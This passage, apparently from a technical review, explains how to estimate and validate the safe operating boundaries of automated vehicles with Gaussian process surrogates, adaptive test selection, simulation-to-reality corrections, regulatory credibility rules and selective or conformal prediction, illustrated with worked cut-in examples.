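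After some tests with results *y*, Gaussian process regression gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for any untested condition:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of tested conditions, k(x) contains those between x and each tested condition, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the variance of random noise in the results. The formulas assume an average of zero before any tests. The prediction is a weighted sum of past results. The uncertainty grows with distance from a tested condition and is near zero at that condition if there is little noise. For a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends only on which conditions were tested, so a surprising result does not increase it.

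If the vehicle passes when the measured quantity is above a limit θ, its probability of passing at x is Φ((μ(x) − θ)/σ(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Gaussian process classification works with pass and fail labels. It fits a hidden score in much the same way, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the score to a probability between 0 and 1. This suits tests that give no natural measurement, but it discards information, because a near miss and a comfortable pass get the same label. A classifier also needs examples of both outcomes, whereas regression can approach the boundary before the vehicle has failed once, because the measured safety margin shrinks as tests get closer to it.

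### Choosing the next test

The search repeats a short loop:

1. Run a few tests spread across the condition space.
2. Fit the surrogate, including its length scales.
3. Score many untested conditions.
4. Simulate the one with the highest score.
5. Add the result, refit and repeat until a stopping rule applies.

Statisticians call this level-set estimation, because it seeks the set of conditions where a function lies above a given level. A popular score is the straddle rule, which Brent Bryan and others proposed in 2005:

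straddle(x) = w × σ(x) − |μ(x) − θ|

The first term rewards uncertainty and the second penalises predictions far from the limit. The weight *w* sets the balance. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, show the effect on a curve with two separate peaks above the limit. With a weight of 1, the search tested only points whose predicted value was already close to the limit, while with a weight of 10 it spaced its tests almost evenly. They instead draw the weight at random for each test, with an average of about 1.25, so that the search alternates between refining and exploring.

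### A cut-in with a known answer

Suppose a car cuts in front of an automated vehicle that is closing on it at *v* = 10 m/s. The vehicle reacts after *t* = 0.5 s and then brakes at *a* = 6 m/s², while the other car keeps its speed. The gap needed to avoid a collision is

vt + v²/(2a) = 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m

A team that does not know this formula could find the boundary by simulation. It would measure the margin, which is the distance left between the cars when the closing speed reaches zero. The simulator lets the cars overlap if they touch, so a negative margin shows how much more distance they needed. The limit θ is zero.

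The team considers gaps from 5 m to 35 m in steps of 0.1 m, and starts by testing the two ends. The Gaussian process has *s* = 10 m, ℓ = 10 m and no noise, and the straddle weight is 1.96. These settings produce the following search:

| Gap tested | Margin | Estimated boundary after refitting | Gap above which P(pass) is at least 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m and 35 m | −8.3 m and 21.7 m | 16.9 m | 26.4 m |
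| 16.9 m | 3.6 m | 14.2 m | 15.5 m |
| 14.2 m | 0.9 m | 13.4 m | 13.5 m |

For each test, the straddle rule selects the current estimate of the boundary, because the predicted margin there is zero and the uncertainty is still large. After four tests, the estimate is within 3 cm of the true value. Repeatedly halving the interval using only pass or fail results would take about eight tests after the first two to narrow it to 12 cm.

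This example is an easy case for the method, because the margin is the gap minus 13.3 m and a straight line through the first two results would have given the exact answer. The search becomes worthwhile when several parameters interact and the boundary is a curve or surface. For example, the vehicle needs only 4.6 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s, but 21.7 m at 10 m/s on a wet road that halves its braking to 3 m/s².

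Those extra parameters also connect the boundary to an operating domain. An operator can't stop other drivers from cutting in with a 12 m gap, but can keep the vehicle off fast roads when they are wet. Developers therefore need to combine the boundary with data on the gaps drivers leave, and restrict attributes such as speed and road surface until dangerous cut-ins are rare enough.

### When to stop

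Most developers stop testing when the budget runs out. This rule is simple, but the number of completed tests does not show whether the boundary is accurate. Developers could instead stop once the surrogate has confidently classified every candidate, but that may never happen. If one candidate gap were exactly on the boundary, at 13.33 m, its predicted probability of passing would stay near 50% however many tests surrounded it.

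Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε, δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, solve this by allowing a third label. A condition can be above the limit, below it, or too close to call, meaning that its true value f(x) lies within ε/2 of the limit. Each condition gets whichever label is most probable. The probability that this label is wrong is

r(x) = min{P(f(x) > θ), P(f(x) ≤ θ), P(|f(x) − θ| > ε/2)}

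The search stops when

1 − Σₓ r(x) ≥ δ

where the sum covers all candidate conditions. With δ = 0.99, the probabilities of a wrong label must add up to no more than 1%. The chance that even one label is wrong cannot exceed this sum, so all the labels are then correct together with at least 99% probability. The same score r(x) also chooses the next test.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested the rule on mathematical functions with 400 candidate points each, and on measurements of impurities in two silicon ingots. Waiting for every point to be classified usually used up the whole budget, while the new rule stopped once accuracy had levelled off. A competing rule with a target accuracy sometimes stopped too early. None of the tests involved driving, and the guarantee assumes that the true function behaves like a draw from the fitted Gaussian process. The rule also needs a finite list of candidates.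 Five parameters with 20 values each give 3.2 million candidates, whose error probabilities must together stay within the same 1%.

*Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its stopping rule on coverage instead. It assumes that each test represents a small region around it, and testing continues until those regions fill a chosen share of the condition space. This rule doesn't depend on a Gaussian process, but its assumption is weakest at the boundary, where neighbouring conditions have different outcomes. The rule also requires many tests when there are many parameters. If a test represents a tenth of the range of each of five parameters, it covers one part in 100,000 of the space.

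### Results from simulated driving

The simplest driving study, *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019), fitted a Gaussian process classifier to tests chosen in advance. A simulated car with radar approached the end of a traffic jam on a bend with a 50 m radius. The researchers varied the car's speed (40–70 km/h), the speed of the last car in the jam (5–20 km/h) and the radar's opening angle (10–25°), and recorded whether the cars collided.

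The researchers drew 100 runs at random and another 100 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads tests evenly over each parameter's range. The boundaries from the two sets differed by up to 4.5 units, compared with 1.25 for sets of 1,000 runs. The units mix km/h and degrees, so these figures have no direct physical meaning, but a boundary from 100 runs still depended noticeably on which runs were drawn. The usual accuracy check hardly revealed this. It used only ten reserved runs from each 100-run set, and the classifier got all ten right in one set and nine in the other.

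Tu and colleagues' method, GUARD, uses a surrogate to choose tests. It starts with 200 tests where uncertainty is greatest, then follows the straddle rule and refits the kernel every 50 tests. They applied it to a motion planner in ten scenarios, including cut-ins, merges and lane changes, each with five parameters and 1,000 tests. The planner failed if it came within 1 m of another vehicle. GUARD labelled a condition as a pass or a fail when the probability of that outcome was at least 70%, and otherwise left it undecided.

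| Method | Share of space classified | Share of failing conditions found | Share of the "pass" region that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Two-way combinations | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

Two-way testing covers every combination of values for each pair of parameters, and HiddenGems searches for the boundary among fixed bins. Both the grid and HiddenGems worked well with one or two parameters, where they could use fine steps, but performed far worse than GUARD with five. The comparison may exaggerate GUARD's advantage, because Tu and colleagues approximated the true outcomes by interpolating between simulated points on a fine grid. Interpolation probably smooths the outcomes, making them easier for a Gaussian process to model.

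Choosing tests near the boundary mattered less than one might expect. When Tu and colleagues replaced the straddle rule with one that seeks the worst failures, the search still found 52.4% of failing conditions, and 6.0% of the region it classified as passing actually failed. They suggest this happened because the failing regions were so small that even severe failures lay close to the boundary.

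The comparison by Winkelmann and colleagues covers more parameters and more kinds of surrogate. They simulated emergency braking (5 parameters), following another car (13), lane keeping (15) and parking (20). The surrogates were a Gaussian process, a deep Gaussian process, an ensemble of decision trees and a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of predictions instead of one. Each search ran for ten rounds of 500 or 1,000 tests, and they repeated it 50 times.

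In the parking scenario, 10,000 evenly spread tests included only about ten serious crashes, and every surrogate predicted such crashes poorly. When the surrogates were used to choose tests near the boundary, the worst surrogate often predicted critical cases better than the best one had with evenly spread tests. Winkelmann and colleagues conclude that the choice of tests matters more than the choice of surrogate.

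The result probably depends on failures being rare. On the functions and ingots that Ishibashi and colleagues used, no selection rule clearly beat testing the most uncertain point. Those problems had only two input dimensions, so an even spread of tests could reach the boundary anyway.

*Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for boundaries between several kinds of outcome, not only pass and fail. The method favours areas where results change sharply between neighbouring tests and areas where few tests exist, then groups the scenarios by outcome. Engineers get pairs of nearly identical scenarios that end differently, which helps them explain what changed the vehicle's decision. In one pair, the scenarios differed mainly in when an underwater vehicle could transmit data. A shorter time window made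 the vehicle abandon a blocked route earlier and save enough fuel to complete its mission.

### Discontinuities, pockets and chance

A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel predicts similar results for nearby conditions. But results jump when the driving software switches from one decision to another, such as from braking to changing lanes. The surrogate then smooths over the jump and puts the boundary in the wrong place. Even without a switch, one length scale may not suit the whole space. Winkelmann and colleagues point out that the time to collision may hardly differ between cut-ins 8 and 10 seconds ahead, but can differ greatly between 1 and 3 seconds.

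A failing region can also be separate from the one the search has found. Suppose that in the cut-in example the vehicle's tracking software briefly loses cars that appear 19 to 21 m ahead, so the vehicle brakes too late. The four tests in the table would give the same results. The team has tested nothing between 16.9 m and 35 m, yet the surrogate predicts a margin of 6.7 m at 20 m with a standard deviation of 0.7 m, which is more than nine standard deviations from the limit. The straddle rule would therefore be very unlikely to select a test there. Reserving part of the budget for random or evenly spread tests is a crude but sensible precaution, though it works only if the failing region is large enough for one of those tests to hit it.

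A boundary based on average outcomes may also be far too permissive, because outcomes vary by chance. Suppose the reaction time varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05 s. The gap needed to avoid a crash then has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the variation follows a normal curve, half of all cut-ins at 13.3 m, where the average margin is zero, end in a crash. Keeping crashes below one in 1,000 requires a gap of 14.9 m. Developers should therefore repeat tests near the boundary, model the spread as well as the average, and define the boundary by an allowed probability of failure. The standard Gaussian process assumes equal noise everywhere, which is doubtful for a vehicle that behaves less predictably close to a decision.

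### More parameters and misplaced confidence

Adaptive testing delays but does not prevent rapid growth in the number of tests needed as parameters are added. On artificial test functions, the best basic search by Mullins and colleagues found the boundaries with under 1,000 tests in two dimensions, but needed more than 10,000 to cover 90% of them in three. In their simulated underwater mission, which had 18 parameters, they made about 850,000 valid runs with each method. The adaptive search found more of the rare outcomes, but its boundary pairs were only 4% to 8% closer together than those from evenly spread tests.

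Many parameters may barely affect the result, and treating them alike wastes tests. Adding irrelevant parameters to a test function reduced the basic search's precision by about 90%. Scaling each parameter by its estimated importance limited the loss to about 15%. This may be why Winkelmann and colleagues found that performance depended more on the complexity of the system's behaviour than on the number of inputs. Developers need not discard a parameter just to keep the list short, but they should check which ones affect the result.

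The surrogates in that comparison were also overconfident in places. With well-chosen tests, three of the four could find 90% of critical cases efficiently in every scenario. For the last 10%, the search was sometimes no better than picking tests at random. The Bayesian neural network had the best overall predictions in three of the four scenarios, but a small share of its predictions were badly wrong, and its probability estimates were often less reliable than those of the other surrogates. Winkelmann and colleagues recommend flexible models for early exploration and steadier ones, such as Gaussian processes, for evidence to support release. This is the right priority for an operating domain, because people are most likely to be hurt in the few conditions that a surrogate gets confidently wrong.

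### From an estimated boundary to an inner region

An estimated boundary is about as likely to be too loose as too strict. All three estimates in the cut-in table happened to be on the safe side. If the team had started with gaps of 1 m and 21 m, the first estimate would have been 12.8 m, at which the vehicle crashes.

A proposed domain should instead be the inner region where the probability of passing is above a stated level. The last column of the table gives the edge of this region for a level of 97.5%. The edge moves from 26.4 m, when the team knows little, to 13.5 m as evidence accumulates. More testing thus enlarges the domain, whereas an estimated boundary can move either way.

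GUARD's 70% threshold is reasonable for finding bugs, but 5.9% of the conditions in its pass region failed. A higher threshold would exclude more of these failures but would also leave more of the space undecided.

Even a high threshold applies to each condition separately, just as the binomial bounds apply to each cell. A claim about the whole region needs a joint bound, such as the one by Ishibashi and colleagues, and the reliability of that bound still depends on the surrogate's accuracy. In the tracking-fault example, the inner region would include the gaps at which the vehicle crashes.

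Developers can get an error probability that does not rely on the surrogate by fixing the region and then running new tests drawn at random from inside it. If 299 independent tests produce no failures, the exact binomial bound puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That rate applies to the simulator and the mix of conditions from which the developers drew the tests. All 299 tests could easily miss a pocket of failures that makes up 0.5% of the region.

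## Carrying a simulated boundary over to real roads

In the simulated cut-in, the vehicle reacted after 0.5 s, braked at 6 m/s² and needed a gap of 13.3 m. Suppose the real vehicle takes 0.8 s to react and brakes at only 5 m/s². At the same closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs

10 × 0.8 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 8 + 10 = 18 m

The simulated boundary therefore allows gaps of 13.3 m to 18 m, at which the real vehicle crashes. More simulation would not expose the error, because every run would use the same wrong reaction time and braking.

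In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use the term "false confidence" for cases where a simulator hides failures because it is easier than reality. A simulator can also produce failures that never happen on the road, which makes the domain smaller than it needs to be. Of the 235 studies they review on the gap between simulation and reality, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, while only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Developers therefore can't use most of this research to work out how far a boundary will move on real roads.

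### Differences that move the boundary

In the cut-in, the slower reaction accounts for 3 m of the 4.7 m shift and the weaker braking for the other 1.7 m. Both effects grow with closing speed, and the total shift rises from 1.9 m at 5 m/s to 12.7 m at 20 m/s. Adding 4.7 m at every speed would therefore make the margin larger than necessary at low speeds and dangerously small at high speeds.

Differences between simulated and real sensor images matter only if they change what the vehicle does or when. If real glare delays detection of the other car by a further 0.5 s, the vehicle needs another 5 m. Unrealistic paint on the simulated car doesn't move the boundary if the detector finds the car just as quickly.

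Other road users can affect either the boundary or how often the vehicle crosses it. If real drivers slow down by 2 m/s as they merge, the closing speed rises to 12 m/s and the needed gap to 24 m. If they instead leave short gaps more often than simulated drivers do, the vehicle still needs 18 m but gets less than that more often. Similarly, the frequency of rain or darkness affects how often the vehicle crosses the boundary but not where the boundary is. These frequencies still affect how tightly developers must restrict the operating domain.

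### Why tests in the middle agree

Five paired tests at a closing speed of 10 m/s would give these results:

| Gap | Simulated margin | Real margin | Simulated result | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −3.3 m | −8.0 m | Crash | Crash |
| 14 m | 0.7 m | −4.0 m | Pass | Crash at 6.3 m/s |
| 17 m | 3.7 m | −1.0 m | Pass | Crash at 3.2 m/s |
| 20 m | 6.7 m | 2.0 m | Pass | Pass |
| 30 m | 16.7 m | 12.0 m | Pass | Pass |

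A team that tested only gaps of 20 m or more could run hundreds of paired simulator and road tests and find that the results always matched.

Comparing margins would reveal the error even at 30 m, but only if the vehicle braked as hard as it could. With that much room, a real vehicle would probably brake gently, since about 2.3 m/s² would be enough. The test would then not show whether the brakes can deliver 5 m/s² or 6 m/s². Near the boundary, the vehicle depends on abilities it rarely uses elsewhere.

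An experiment with a small-scale car on indoor tracks shows a similar pattern. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a digital copy of the car and its tracks and ran matching scenarios in simulation and reality. They tested an end-to-end network, which steers directly from camera images, and a modular system, which finds obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. The easy scenario had two obstacles on straight sections, and the hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The last scenario took place in an unfamiliar room. They also ran a mixed-reality version that inserted virtual objects into the real car's sensor data as it drove.

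| Scenario and system | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

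In the hard scenario, the simulator's results were wrong for both systems, in opposite directions, so no single correction could have fixed them. Anyone who had run only the easy scenario would have trusted the simulator.

The number of runs is small. If the modular system's true failure rate were the same in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 and 4 of 8 would still occur about 8% of the time. A split of 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 would occur less than 1% of the time. The runs also repeat a few layouts with a toy-sized car, so the failure rates don't apply to road vehicles.

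The experiment is more useful for identifying causes. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight hard runs, so perception had caused the failures. The simulated car also had a vehicle-dynamics error, with a left-turn radius of about 1 m instead of the real car's 1.8 m. Using the real car with simulated sensor data removed that error, but the end-to-end system still failed all five hard runs, so correcting only the vehicle dynamics would not have fixed the wrong result.

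### Pairing tests and shrinking the domain

To carry a simulated boundary over to the road, developers can follow these steps:

1. Choose conditions on both sides of the simulated boundary, and continue outwards until the real vehicle passes comfortably. Vary speed, road surface and any other attribute that could change the shift.
2. Run each condition in the simulator and on a closed track, with the same driving software and the same rule for passing. Repeat both.
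3. Count all four combinations of pass and fail. The most important figure is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality.
4. Model how much the simulator overstates the margin under different conditions.
5. Shrink the domain by a buffer that covers this overstatement.
6. Confirm the smaller domain with new real tests inside it.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared benchmarks of this kind, with the full pass/fail table and separate figures for routine and near-boundary cases. Most developers will have to collect their own pairs for now, since 188 of the 235 studies in the review report no public code, data or tools.

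Real tests near the boundary will include crashes, so the track needs a soft target in place of the other car. The speed at impact can still be used to calculate how much more braking distance the vehicle needed. If it hits the target at 6.3 m/s and its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², it needed another 4 m to avoid the collision.

Conformal calibration, which set the threshold for the DLR coverage map, can also set the buffer. If a team has 19 pairs and the simulator overstates the margin by at most 5.5 m in any of them, there is at least a 95% chance that it will overstate the margin by no more than that in a new case. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the team would move the limit from 13.3 m to 18.8 m. A 99% chance would require at least 99 pairs.

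This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the 19 pairs and the new case wouldn't change their joint distribution. Pairs at 10 m/s therefore can't provide a buffer for 20 m/s. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds on average across test cases, not for each scenario. If only one of the 19 pairs was on a wet road, the buffer could be too small on most wet roads and still be large enough 95% of the time overall.

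The developers must then turn the buffer into a limit on something an operator can control, such as speed. Suppose they had accepted the original domain because drivers almost never leave a gap of less than 13.3 m. The real vehicle can cope with that gap if the closing speed is no more than 8.2 m/s. Reducing the permitted closing speed from 10 m/s to 8.2 m/s would make up for the simulator's error, before any allowance for uncertainty.

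The last step needs two groups of real-road tests. The first group is drawn at random from the smaller domain to estimate the failure rate. If 59 of these tests are run without a failure, the rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Few of them will fall near the boundary, so the developers should run a second group there to check whether the buffer was large enough. As in simulation, these boundary tests shouldn't count towards the failure rate.

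### Learning the difference with few real tests

A multi-fidelity surrogate learns from simulated and real results together. A common form is

real(x) = c × sim(x) + δ(x)

where sim(x) is a surrogate fitted to many simulated tests, c is a scaling factor, and δ(x) is a second surrogate for the remaining difference. In the cut-in, c is 1 and δ is −4.7 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s, whatever the gap. A few real tests could establish that, whereas mapping the whole boundary from real tests alone would take many more.

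The method assumes that the difference varies more simply than the real outcome does. Where this assumption fails, the surrogate's predictions can be wrong even when their estimated uncertainty is low. Suppose the team runs real tests only at 5 m/s and 10 m/s and fits a straight line to the shift. The line predicts a shift of 10.2 m at 20 m/s, but the true shift is 12.7 m, so the vehicle would crash at gaps inside the predicted boundary. The real tests could also miss a fault that exists only in the real tracking software if it affects only a narrow range of gaps between those tested.

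The surrogate can help choose the next real test, as it did in simulation. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applies this idea to robots, varying camera viewpoint, table height and object position within a budget of 100 real trials. It compares six combinations of surrogate and selection rule. Its goal is to estimate performance over a fixed set of configurations, so a team looking for a boundary would need a different selection rule, such as the straddle rule.

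### Correcting simulated averages

Once the domain is fixed, developers may want to know its average performance or failure rate. They can improve that estimate by using the simulator as a control variate, which is a cheap measurement that tends to rise and fall with the expensive one. In *Sim2Val* (2025), Luo, Yang and colleagues use *n* paired tests, with real results F and simulated results G, plus *k* tests run only in simulation, with results G′:

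estimate = average of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × average of G′

If the simulated results in the pairs happen to be unusually good, the real ones probably are too, and the formula corrects for that luck. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Even unlimited simulation can remove only a share ρ² of the variance, which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 and 25% for 0.5.

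Luo and colleagues tested this on real drives and on copies of those drives from a neural reconstruction simulator. The simulator rebuilds a logged drive from its sensor recordings and renders new camera views if the vehicle leaves its original path. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated measurements of the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, and another 781 measurements from simulation alone. The paired measurements had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without it, they would have needed 807 real samples for the same precision.

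This is probably close to the best case, because the real and simulated vehicles used the same driving policy and the simulated one had little reason to leave the recorded path. In a near-crash, the simulated vehicle might brake or swerve differently from the real one, and the simulator would then have to generate what the cameras would see and how other drivers would react. An average closest distance also gives little information about the few encounters that nearly ended in a collision.

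The gain nearly disappears when the correlation is weak. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by only 0.3%. Training a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance still fell by only about 6%.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea. In its basic form, it sets β to 1 and adds the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs to the simulated average. Suppose 10,000 simulated runs have a failure rate of 1%, and 100 pairs contain one simulated failure and four real ones. The corrected failure rate is 1% + (4% − 1%) = 4%. If the simulated failure is also one of the four real failures, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 from the real tests alone. The improvement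 is small because the simulator missed three of the four real failures.

Inside a well-chosen domain, the simulated vehicle may pass every test. The pass/fail result then never varies, so it can't improve the estimate. Developers should instead use the simulated margin, which still varies between tests.

Neither method requires an accurate simulator, since a poor one mainly makes the estimate less precise. But both require the pairs and the additional simulated tests to come from the same mix of conditions as the driving they are meant to represent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real data collection often favours interesting or dangerous situations, which violates this assumption. Choosing pairs near the boundary also violates it, so the developers would have to reweight those pairs or collect random ones.

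Pairing real tests with simulated ones can be inexact. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which applies prediction-powered inference to robots that handle objects, notes that researchers can't run the simulator on the real environment, only on a simulated counterpart. For a cut-in, the simulated gap, speeds and road surface must match the actual conditions on the track, even where those differed from the test plan.

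### What credibility rules ask for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes rules on when a manufacturer may rely on virtual tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer must characterise the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, for instance by comparing different modelling approaches. It must also aim to separate uncertainty that it can only estimate from uncertainty that it can reduce. In the cut-in, the manufacturer can only estimate how much the reaction time varies randomly from run to run, but it can find out whether the average is 0.5 s or 0.8 s by measuring the real vehicle.

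The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook" and keeps it up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The approval authority may audit the handbook, run physical tests, or both.

On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems, which will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposal for the parallel global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, existing UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any extrapolation beyond the conditions compared. A developer who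 validated the simulator only at large gaps would have to justify using it at a gap of 14 m.

There is less agreement on how large a buffer should be. After a May 2026 workshop on introducing virtual testing into vehicle rules, France listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters still to be agreed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises five credibility frameworks for relying largely on what manufacturers report about themselves, and for assessing individual models instead of the assembled simulator. The second criticism matters for a boundary because the models' errors add up. If an assessor allowed each model to shift the needed gap by up to 3 m, the reaction and braking models in the cut-in would both pass, although together they shift it by 4.7 m.

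Euro NCAP (2025), which rates the safety of new cars, relies less on self-reporting. The manufacturer compares its simulator with physical tests, then submits predicted results for a grid of conditions. Euro NCAP picks cells of this grid at random and tests them physically. However, its procedure allows idealised perception, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, so it may not reveal the kind of failure that affected the small-scale car.

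Random selection can also miss an error at the boundary. If the simulator is wrong in 10 of 100 cells and the assessor tests five at random, the assessor has a 58% chance of missing all ten. The assessor should therefore include some cells next to the inferred domain's boundary.

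## Declining to act on unreliable inputs

Even inside a well-tested domain, some camera frames will be too dark, blurred or unusual for a model to interpret reliably. Selective prediction lets the model decline to answer on such inputs. Developers need a score that estimates how unreliable each output is, and a threshold above which the model declines. They then report the acceptance rate, which is the share of inputs the model answers, and the error rate on those inputs. Both are needed because a model could avoid all errors by declining every input.

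Suppose developers run a pedestrian detector on 1,000 frames, each from a different drive, and it gets 20 of them wrong. They try ten thresholds, five of which give these results:

| Frames accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound (one-sided 95%) | Bound corrected for ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 900 | 9 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
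| 600 | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

With 4 errors among 800 accepted frames, the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate is about 1.1%. This bound is too low if the developers chose the threshold from the ten candidates after seeing the results. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% chance of a wrong bound equally among the ten thresholds, which raises the bound to about 1.6%. Declining more frames hardly helps, because fewer accepted frames remain as evidence. The corrected bound is higher for 300 accepted frames with no errors than for 800 with four.

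### A region of images

The accepted inputs, whose scores are at or below the threshold, form an estimated competence region, and its boundary rarely matches a condition that anyone could name. Suppose the 1,000 frames have the same mix of weather and light as the four-cell example, and the detector accepts 90% of frames on dry days, 75% on rainy days, 63% on dry nights and 30% on rainy nights. The region then includes 15 of the 50 rainy-night frames and excludes 60 of the 600 dry-day frames, so an operator can't use it to decide whether to send the vehicle out on a rainy night.

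To investigate why a model declined to act, developers can look for the parts of the image that lowered its competency score. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) compares five ways to do this. These methods may lead developers to an unfamiliar object, but they must still name it and decide whether it belongs in the operating domain's list of attributes.

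### Estimating competence

The simplest score is the model's own confidence, but a network can be confidently wrong about something it has never seen. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, call a model competent on an input x if

P(error < δ | x) > ε

where δ is the largest tolerable error and ε is the required probability of staying below it. Their estimator, ALICE, multiplies two quantities. One is the estimated probability that the input resembles the training data, which they base on its distance from the training examples in the network's internal features. The other is the probability that the error is below δ if the input does resemble them. If these are 0.9 and 0.95, the score is 0.855, and a system that requires 0.9 declines.

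Rajendran and LeVine trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object, then mixed in photographs of house numbers, which it could not label correctly. When house numbers made up 90% of the test images, ALICE separated the two groups with an average precision of 0.87, compared with 0.46 for the network's own confidence. The first quantity in ALICE's score is only loosely a probability, because it is the share of training examples that lie further out than the new input. Even a typical training image therefore gets about 0.5. Rajendran and LeVine found the complete score fairly well calibrated on small image sets, but developers would have to check its calibration again for road scenes.

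ALICE also assumes the model is incompetent on anything unlike its training data. This is cautious, but it could rule out a new town where the model would work well.

### Accepting 95% of familiar data

In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested whether a score can identify the unfamiliar inputs that a model handles well. They trained image classifiers on several kinds of data, such as photographs, art and sketches, and tested them on another kind, such as cartoons. They combined nine classifiers, nine scores and 32 tasks, and set each score threshold to accept 95% of familiar data.

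The table compares the medians of two of the scores: the distance to the nearest training examples in the network's feature space, and the model's confidence.

| Unfamiliar data | Score | Accuracy gained by declining | Difference from accuracy on familiar data | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image style (PACS) | Distance | 11 points | 0 points | 66% |
| New image style (PACS) | Confidence | 7 points | −4 points | 84% |
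| Wildlife cameras in new places (TerraIncognita) | Distance | 32 points | −8 points | 37% |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (TerraIncognita) | Confidence | 4 points | −38 points | 85% |
| Simulated interiors of new cars (SVIRO) | Distance | 4 points | 0 points | 28% |
| Simulated interiors of new cars (SVIRO) | Confidence | 4 points | 0 points | 60% |

Declining unreliable inputs usually improved accuracy, but often didn't restore it to the level seen on familiar data. With the wildlife cameras, the confidence score still accepted 85% of images even though accuracy had fallen sharply. The distance score did much better there, but accuracy on the images it accepted varied widely, from 36 points below the familiar level to 4 points above it across the middle 90% of cases. A threshold set to accept 95% of familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee a particular acceptance rate or error rate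 in a new place.

Müller and colleagues also tried setting the threshold by accuracy. They used familiar data to estimate the probability of an error at each score, then accepted only inputs whose estimated error probability was no higher than the model's usual error rate. With the better of two scores, this usually returned accuracy to its level on familiar data, but it accepted few inputs and still failed on some datasets. Training methods intended to make classifiers robust to new data gave no consistent improvement inside the competence region.

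### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a different question. The model always answers, but its answer is a set of possibilities large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the model and fix it.
2. Set aside *n* calibration examples that played no part in training.
3. Calculate a score for each, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions of a car.
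4. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the limit q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the permitted share of misses. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input, return every answer whose score would be at most q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.05, *k* is 95. With fewer than 19 examples, *k* exceeds *n*, and the only valid set contains every possible answer. The same calibration set the threshold for the DLR coverage map.

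If the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, then

P(truth is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

no matter how bad the model is, because a bad model simply gets larger sets. The conformal literature calls this probability coverage, which is unrelated to the acceptance rate.

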